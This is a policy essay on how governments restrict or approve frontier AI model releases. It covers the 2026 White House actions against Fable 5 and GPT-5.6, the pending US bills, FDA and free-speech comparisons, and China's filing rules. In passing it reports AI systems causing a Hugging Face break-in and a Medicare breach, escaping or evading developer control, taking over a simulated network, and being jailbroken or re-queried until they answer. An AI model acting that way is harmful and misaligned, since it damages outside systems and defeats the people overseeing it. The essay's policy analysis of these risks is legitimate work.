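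OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government names and the government gave feedback. Nobody outside the process knew what made a customer acceptable. The FDA, by contrast, decides which uses a drug may be sold for and ordinarily lets doctors decide who gets it.

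OpenAI described the arrangement as a short-term step taken at the government's request. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people defending computer systems. OpenAI's own tests had put the model below the company's most serious category of cyber risk. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not build a complete working attack by itself.

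OpenAI was entitled to agree to the request, but refusing would have been risky because the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market overnight. On the other hand, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected a broad release within weeks. GPT-5.6 did become generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

The restriction applied to OpenAI's customers but not to OpenAI. While the government was checking who could buy the model, the company was using it in the internal tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

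### The framework completed in August

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by the August 1 deadline but did not publish it. The June order required only the method of measuring cyber abilities and the threshold for coverage to be classified. Asked about the rest, an official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" the contents to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

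On August 4 officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. Those who attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). People briefed on the meetings described the contents to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that the developer keeps the parameters private, with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. Neither of these conditions has a clear definition.
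- The government can examine the model for 30 days before release. During that time the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office is responsible.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models once someone has released them.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. That makes the results more relevant to the product, but it leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find. Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds, because nobody can recall them after release. But the exclusion does match what a voluntary American framework could realistically achieve, since Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit their models.

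Secrecy is a particular problem for a voluntary system. Some in the industry told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about (*White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026). In a post quoted in Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it doesn't apply to who the reviewers are, the steps of the review or how a company can respond to a bad result.

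CAISI's reports might have filled some of the gap, but officials had told the office to stop publishing them while the agencies put the executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On September 29 the White House announced a second executive order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*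 (Mascellino, 2026).

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a schedule with a White House task force chaired by the director of national intelligence. By December 31 each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that these pledges are voluntary and that the auditors' work has no deadline.

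By the end of 2026, the administration was asking companies to supervise themselves with the help of auditors they hire. The accord covers how a company is run, while the August framework covers particular models, so one doesn't obviously replace the other. The administration has not publicly explained how the two relate, and it has not given up the export power it used in June.

### Compared with an FDA refusal

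The FDA can keep a drug off the market for years, far longer than the White House restricted either company's models. But it has to follow rules that the company knows in advance:

| | FDA refusal | Fable 5 withdrawal | GPT-5.6 restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published standard | "Substantial evidence", defined by statute | None | None |
| Named decision-maker | A senior FDA official | Reportedly the commerce secretary | Two White House offices, no named official |
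| Written reasons | A letter to the company, now usually public | A letter without details | None made public |
| Deadline | Officially 6 to 10 months | None made public | None made public |
| Route of appeal | New evidence, an appeal to the agency, the courts | Private negotiation | Private negotiation |

The lack of a standard probably did the most damage, because the other protections depend on having one. Even if Lutnick had sent Anthropic detailed reasons, the company could not have shown that Fable 5 met the requirement, because nobody had said what it was. If the standard had been, for example, "no more useful to an attacker than models already on sale", Anthropic's comparison with older models would have directly answered the charge.

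The courts offered little help either. The 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency's actions. A company could still bring a constitutional claim, but resolving it would probably take much longer than 18 days.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes FDA-style approval for AI, concluded that the White House's system was worse. An agency created by Congress has to stay within the powers Congress gave it, publish its reasoning and let companies contest its decisions. Cato argues that under the White House's system, nobody knows what made these models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. In August, the Cato Institute (2026) objected that the hidden framework would also keep outsiders from following the reasoning behind an evaluation.

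Cato's comparison is sound but a little generous to the FDA, which reversed several refusals in 2026 after companies complained to the White House. Still, outsiders could at least see those reversals, because the earlier rejections were on record. The Fable 5 case doesn't support Cato's inference that companies which refuse the voluntary tests will face retaliation, because Anthropic had cooperated with government testers before the launch. The case does show that cooperating didn't protect the company.

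Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who was about to join OpenAI, made a more basic criticism. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and he meant the administration too. He expected that officials, lacking a standard, would refuse every request for a general release. Instead, the government approved Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and both were on general sale by July 9, more than three weeks before the framework was ready. But it never said what the companies had done to qualify, which supports his main point.

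Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, similarly called the system "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Critics also worry that officials could use it to favor some companies over others. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February, and Just Security reports speculation that the administration was targeting Anthropic. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against that, although OpenAI got a negotiated preview while Anthropic got an order on a Friday evening. A written explanation would have made it possible to judge whether the difference was justified.

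### The case for acting first

The administration had good reason to worry about these models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 could have given much of that ability to anyone with a subscription, including criminals and hostile governments. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was similarly meant to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before such users got the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Despite his criticism, Ball considers the security concerns serious and legitimate.

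A careful review before release would not have removed the need for some emergency power. Several groups of testers examined Fable 5 before its launch, but the report that alarmed the government still came afterwards. A jailbreak can spread within hours, while a hearing takes days or weeks to arrange. Officials may also be relying on intelligence they can't share with the company. Wrongly withdrawing a model is also easier to correct than wrongly leaving it available, because the developer can switch it back on in a day, but nobody can undo an attack on a hospital.

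Just Security adds that without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have no option but to issue private orders to individual companies. Officials who believed on June 12 that Fable 5 was dangerous had to use whatever law they could find.

Drug law shows how an emergency power can have limits. The secretary of health can suspend a drug's approval immediately if it poses an "imminent hazard" to the public, but must then promptly offer the company an expedited hearing. In 1977 the secretary used this power to suspend approval of phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

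The same rule would have let the government suspend Fable 5 just as quickly. Officials would then have had to give Anthropic written reasons within days and show any classified evidence to staff with security clearances. Someone who had not issued the order could have heard the company's reply. Anthropic had already said by the evening of June 12 that other public models could do what the report described, and CAISI could have checked that claim fairly quickly. A hearing the following week might have ended the suspension early or shown why it had to continue.

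A law written for AI could also allow a narrower order. The government worried about one kind of use, but export controls restrict who may receive a technology, not what they may do with it. Under such a law, officials could have told Anthropic to block all cybersecurity requests until it had repaired the filter, and left Fable 5 available for everything else.

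## Bills in Congress that would let the government refuse a release

In June 2026, officials had no law designed for blocking dangerous AI models, and they used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. By December, members of Congress had drafted such laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has passed, and because unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in January, when Democrats take control.

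The bills differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. MONITOR would keep a model off the market until officials approve it, while FRONTIER, as introduced in July, would let it go on sale unless officials step in. The table also includes an older bill that would have assigned the testing to the Energy Department.

| Bill | Who tests | What a developer needs before release | How the government can stop a model |
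|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy Department | Participation in the tests | No express power to refuse after a bad result |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Private verifiers, for the largest developers | A published report on the model | Emergency order |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | No binding federal safety standard to meet | Power to block dangerous models |
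| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Government approval | Withholding approval |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests, and compliance with federal safety standards | Blocking the release, or an emergency halt |

### Testing without a verdict

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Their developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over whatever the department asked for, including the model's parameters and training data. A developer that released a model without meeting these requirements would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

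The bill would require a developer to cooperate with the department before releasing a model, but it doesn't make release depend on good results. A company could hand over a model, watch it fail and sell it anyway. A slow department wouldn't hold up a release either, although an official could perhaps keep asking for more material, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent system to Congress within about a year.

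### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced their bill on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. According to the essay *Congress moves at tech pace*, they took it from the frontier-model part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released seven weeks earlier.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Any developer of such a model would have to publish a report on it, including the results of its risk assessments, by the day of release. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and have an outside audit every year. Only companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in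 spending would have to hire a licensed private verifier.

The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing the likelihood and size of each. This is closer to the FDA's reasoning than most AI proposals, which look only at danger. But the verifier would assess the company's whole safety program, and would have to report only once every six months. A model released the day after a report could be on sale for almost six months before the next scheduled one. If the verifier decided that a model's new abilities had made its last report wrong, it would have to send a supplement within seven days. The regulator could also order an extra assessment at any time, but neither the supplement nor the assessment would necessarily come before release.

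The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed in one of several ways, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control. Information doesn't count if people can already find it somewhere other than an AI model. An American developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous instructions by pointing out that a Chinese open-weight model gives the same ones. The developer might still make that argument about weapons, because another clause covers only help that is "not publicly available" and doesn't specify whether help from a free model counts as public.

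The bill covers internal use more fully than most release-gate proposals do. The largest developers' verifiers would have to assess it, and large developers would send the regulator a summary of its risks about every three months. Every frontier developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over the model. The bill doesn't define loss of control. If the Medicare breach counted, OpenAI would have had to report it to the federal government by around August 15, since its security team had recorded the breach by August 12. The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

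### How an emergency order would work

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary found that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, then a final one. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too pressing to wait.

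| Step | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks for a hearing | 10 days after the provisional order | The secretary can issue a final order without one |
| Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request | The provisional order still ends on day 45 |
| Provisional order | 45 days at most | It lapses, and the secretary can't issue another on the same facts |
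| Final order | 90 days | It lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding |
| Secretary answers a request to lift the order | 14 days | The bill doesn't provide for this, so the order presumably stands |

Most of these defaults favor the company. If the company asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, the government then has five days to issue a final order before the model can go back on sale. At the hearing, the secretary has to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it.

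Violating an order could bring a fine of $10 million a day and, if the violation was willful, up to ten years in prison. Violating the bill's other main duties could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. The smallest company that needs a verifier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years, takes in about $4.6 million a day, which is less than half the larger fine. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and might be willing to pay the fine, which makes the prison term important.

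If this bill had been law in June, Anthropic would have received the preliminary reasons for the Fable 5 order, a description of the dangerous conduct, and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days. Officials could also have restricted only certain uses, which export controls did not let them do.

But a provisional order could have covered the whole 18-day suspension. The secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, and courts can't review them until a final order follows, except on some constitutional claims. Officials might also have struggled to justify the order, because the Amazon report described only a few software flaws that several weaker models could also find, which falls far short of $1 billion in damage.

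Officials could perhaps have bypassed the law by using export controls. The bill would bar every official, including the president, from restricting a model by other means on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, but not from using export controls on some lesser national security ground. The June letter did not specify the ground.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. For an open-weight model, it would not bind anyone who has already downloaded a copy and has no connection to the developer.

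### What changed between July and December

The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. Scott Peters, a cosponsor, said in a statement from Congressman Obernolte's office that the bill would replace state-by-state rules with clear, uniform ones. Companies badly wanted this change, but many safety advocates considered it too large a concession. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but harmful on balance because it would override so many state laws.

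None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three. Obernolte has not signed on to the bill, but they report that he and Trahan are still talking.

Drug companies have more protection from state regulation. In 2014 a federal judge blocked a Massachusetts ban on Zohydro, an opioid painkiller, because the FDA had approved the drug. If a federal AI law sets only a minimum, a developer could win federal approval and still face a stricter test in California. That test could protect the public if the federal review is inadequate, but it also weakens one of the main reasons a company might accept federal review.

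Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system, with approval required before any covered model is released. Licensed private verifiers would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Officials did decide when Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 could go on general sale, but a statute would give companies a law to cite when they thought a refusal was wrong. In September, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside the companies and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

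The SAFE AI Act comes closer to the national laboratory described earlier, because the government would test models itself. Its evaluators would work inside the companies and examine models before internal or public use. Unlike the METR staff now at Anthropic, they would be there by law, so a company couldn't end the arrangement after a critical report. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

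The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. Hugging Face would presumably have had a claim against OpenAI under such a rule. The draft would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough power to ban fully automated AI research. Drug regulators have no similar power, because drugs don't help to invent new drugs.

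It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, since one of its sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. She said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That would put the burden of proof on the company, as drug law does. Jacobs describes the emergency power more narrowly, as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

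The secretary would get that emergency power almost at once, but most other provisions would take 18 months to start. The July version of FRONTIER was no faster, giving its regulator 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers and the largest developers up to a year after the first license to hire one. For the first year or more, either law would work mainly through emergency orders, issued before the government had finished building the testing system meant to inform them.

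Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state laws. John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are among the senators involved in such talks. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) judged in October that their bill was far from a deal. They also report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". A power to stop a model therefore has some support in both parties, while licensing so far has much less support among Republicans.

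### Approval compared with a power to block

Suppose 20 frontier models a year reach a regulator that has the staff to examine 12. If every model needs approval before release, the staff shortage delays the other eight, which hurts the companies and their customers. If the regulator can only block releases, those eight go on sale unexamined and the public bears the risk.

The rule also affects whether the regulator will get more staff. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees because slow reviews were costing them sales. AI companies that can release a model before its review is finished would not have that reason to want a bigger agency.

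The two systems also require different evidence. Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network. Under an approval law, Anthropic would then have to show that its safeguards would keep attackers from using that ability. Under FRONTIER, the secretary would have to show that the model presented an imminent risk of enormous harm, and Anthropic's lawyers would point out that the simulated network had no defenders.

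A power to block releases has advantages over an approval system. It leaves harmless models alone, doesn't make every release wait for an office that could lose its budget or director, and makes officials explain why they blocked a release. It also limits the damage a hostile administration can do by never answering. If a model's dangers are already well understood, a quick block might protect the public about as well as an approval system. Blocking works less well against dangers nobody has looked for yet, because the government will seldom have the evidence it needs on the day of release.

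Congress could let developers release routine updates if the regulator missed its deadline, but require them to wait for a decision on any model much more capable than those on the market. The law could let the regulator extend the deadline once, with written reasons, and after that let the company ask a court to order a decision. This would avoid both the automatic approvals that drug companies got before 1962 and indefinite delays.

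### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make CAISI's tests compulsory but let a company release its model after a bad result, or without one if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology questions who would do the assessments. OpenAI assumes that a new industry of private assessors will appear, but the institute suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier companies.

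Under the blueprint, nobody can block a release, so it relies on liability to make companies take a bad result seriously. A developer whose model causes severe harm could not count on blanket protection from lawsuits. The institute notes that OpenAI states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to turn it into a workable standard.

Liability could help a lot when the victim knows which model did the damage, as Hugging Face eventually did. It works less well when an attacker has used a renamed model, or when the harm costs more than the developer could pay. A company worth $10 billion has little more to lose from causing $500 billion in damage than from causing $10 billion.

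Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and the draft became public in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

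An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security (New Vision, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, 2026). Safety advocates criticized the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

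Both bills use thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but FRONTIER's list of dangers is longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hashim's point about current law also has some force. The Commerce Department can now send a letter about a model without meeting any published threshold, so a statute that allowed blocking only above a high threshold would reduce officials' power. After June, that might be a fair trade for a clear procedure, but it is strange to call it a safety measure. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

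In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It includes compulsory risk assessments and outside evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This would restrict use inside the company, where the 2026 incidents began.

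David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. His suspicion is reasonable, because when the head of a leading company asks for regulation of its industry, the rules may well favor that company over newcomers.

Supporters of such rules can reply that the burden would fall on the leading companies. Congressman Obernolte's office made this argument for FRONTIER in July, saying that smaller companies can go on building without the paperwork because the bill ties its duties to very large AI spending. Whichever company had a stronger model would also lose the most from a compulsory wait before using it. But with a spending threshold, a challenger would still face the full set of rules just as it became a serious rival. Whether the large companies had captured the system would depend mostly on who wrote the tests and how easily a newcomer could pass them.

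### Whether refusing a model restrains speech

An AI model produces text, so a law that keeps it off the market might count as prior restraint, or censorship in advance, as Neil Chilson argues. American courts presume such censorship unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. The FDA can usually refuse a drug without a First Amendment argument because a drug isn't speech. Free-speech disputes in drug law are mostly about what companies may say about their products.

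Developers can cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Bernstein* (1999), another appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption code was a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew that decision to rehear the case. Developers also choose what a model will and won't say, much as an editor does, and users have their own right to receive information.

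On the other side, people value a model's parameters mostly for what they do, and no one reads those billions of numbers for their ideas. Courts allow more regulation of what software does than of what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, even though it considered the program speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The same year, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted Congress's national security reasons.

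The argument probably depends on what the reviewer tests. Refusing a release because the model breaks into computer networks concerns conduct, while refusing it because the model explains how to culture a pathogen concerns information. A refusal because the model spreads political falsehoods would almost certainly fail. The government can sometimes block even information about weapons. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped that case after another publication printed similar material, and open-weight models would make this problem common.

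If courts treated a model as speech, drug-style approval would be especially vulnerable to legal challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board that must approve films before theaters can show them has to decide quickly, bear the burden of proving that a film is unprotected, and get a prompt ruling from a judge. FDA review does nearly the opposite, since the company bears the burden of proof and the product stays off the market during the review.

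FRONTIER's emergency orders come closer to meeting *Freedman*'s requirements because the secretary has to prove the case and the orders expire automatically. The provisional order is the weak point because it can last 45 days without a judge's involvement. The bill preserves constitutional challenges to the emergency power and to the secretary's authority, but it isn't clear that a company could use this to argue that a particular provisional order violated its right to speak. MONITOR's approval requirement would be harder to defend, and its supporters would have to persuade a court that *Freedman*, a film censorship case, doesn't apply to safety testing.

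### How judges would review a refusal

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

Courts still defer to agencies on technical facts. A court reviewing a refusal usually asks whether the agency considered the important evidence and explained its decision, and the Supreme Court held in 1983 that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 2025 the Court unanimously rejected a claim by makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids that the FDA had unfairly changed what it wanted from them before refusing their applications. Courts would probably show similar deference to a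 refusal based on a well-run test of a model.

A refusal usually raises questions of both fact and law. Suppose the commerce secretary uses FRONTIER to stop a model that can plan the release of a pathogen, though no one is known to be planning one. The government's testers would have the advantage on the factual question of whether the model can do this, but whether the danger is "imminent" is a question of law.

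FRONTIER defines imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. On one reading, only the risk has to be present, not the catastrophe, so any model that can give such help today qualifies and the emergency power is close to a general veto. The other reading gives more weight to the word "imminent" and requires the secretary to wait for signs that an attack is coming. Before 2024, a court would probably have accepted whichever reading the department chose. Now judges would choose for themselves, and one ruling could decide whether the law can be used before release or only in a crisis.

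People who welcome this cite what happened in June. The president can probably dismiss anyone who runs an AI regulator but can't dismiss a judge, so independent courts may be a company's best protection against a politically motivated refusal. Requiring judges to find the best reading of a law also stops officials from stretching an emergency law to cover their current concerns.

The opposing argument is that the technology will change faster than Congress can amend the definitions. A judge in 2030 may have to decide what lawmakers meant by "substantial modification" in 2027, when the kind of system at issue didn't exist yet and the engineers on each side disagree. Congress can reduce this problem by explicitly delegating the choice to the regulator, which *Loper Bright* still permits. FRONTIER does this in part. It requires the regulator to write rules on which changes to a model count as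 substantial, and lets it raise the computing threshold but not lower it if smaller models become dangerous.

An explicit law would at least help with the major questions doctrine. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have expected clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic importance. A licensing system built from export controls would be open to that objection, while MONITOR's would rest on a statute that plainly authorizes it.

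A company that won in court might still gain little. Under FRONTIER, it would sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have ten days to set a schedule but no deadline for ruling. Suing wouldn't suspend the order, and the secretary could renew it every 90 days. A nine-month wait for a ruling would take up most of the 10 to 15 months that the critics estimate a model is worth selling.

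## China's registration rule and the European Union's power to withdraw models

Congress is still debating whether a model should need official approval before release or be allowed on the market unless officials object. China already requires a chatbot to pass a safety assessment and be listed on a government register before it opens to the Chinese public. The European Union lets developers release a model without prior approval, but since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to withdraw it from the market.

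### Who has to register in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, began by regulating the algorithms that choose what people see online. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a survey of Chinese AI rules from the law firm Han Kun, describes a 2022 regulation that made companies register some of these algorithms and assess their safety. A 2023 regulation did much the same for AI-generated text, voices and images. The rule for chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023.

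China's registration rule covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the general public. A company that uses a model only in its own offices or laboratory doesn't have to register.

The company first assesses its own service and submits a report to the cyberspace office of its province, which checks the documents and can test the service. The national office then does its own review and adds the service to the public list. Chinese law calls this "filing", not licensing, but a service covered by the rule can't properly open to the public until the filing is complete.

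In China, a company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed goes through a lighter local registration. This is one way to divide responsibility when a start-up builds a medical chatbot on another company's model. The developer is responsible for the model, and the start-up is responsible for what it adds.

### The question banks

A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out what the company should test. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The standard is formally only recommended, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing system.

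The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions likely to draw out bad answers and updates it at least once a month. The questions have to cover 31 risks. It builds two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. It then tests samples:

| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable |
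| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

The first eight risks are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and spreading pornography or harmful falsehoods. Nine more concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals such as defamation, and unreliable answers in fields like medicine and finance.

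None of the 31 is about what a model can do, and the standard doesn't test whether a model can break into computer networks, help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. A question about making a bomb might come under terrorism or national security, but the tester would judge only the text of the answer. An agent that took over a hospital's computers without writing anything offensive could pass. The committee behind the standard published a voluntary framework in 2024 that does discuss weapons and loss of control, but companies don't have to meet it to register.

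The pass marks also suit offensive content much better than dangerous abilities. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive content, because the 90 percent pass mark applies to the model's raw answers and the company must also screen what users type. But if a model refuses 95 percent of requests for help with a nerve agent, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times would get at least one answer about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>).

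The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a sensible way to train a model, but the model will then do better on those questions than on ones it wasn't trained on.

The limit on refusals is a good idea because a company could otherwise pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it can't avoid politics altogether. An American reviewer could set a similar limit for harmless programming requests, which Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocked more often than the old filter did.

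### Delays, refusals and the number of services

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Local offices had also registered 435 apps built on filed models. The CAC added 48 services and 46 apps in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 services and 49 apps for March and April, which brings the totals to about 868 services and 530 apps.

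The CAC cleared about 37 services a month in 2025. At that rate, its total for five weeks nearly matched the number of novel drugs the FDA's drug center approved in the whole year. Most of these services are not frontier models, though, and checking answers to a question bank is far less work than reviewing a clinical trial.

The official lists include only services that passed, and the CAC doesn't regularly publish refusals or waiting times, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate or a typical wait. The available cases suggest that the process takes months more often than weeks. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until August 31, about two weeks after the rule took effect. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* that the company's model had failed the first time for reasons that weren't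 very clear. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

Politics may also cause delays. In June 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC was holding up an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer AI features on Chinese iPhones, and people familiar with the application blamed tensions with the United States. If they were right, the delay had little to do with the model's answers to test questions.

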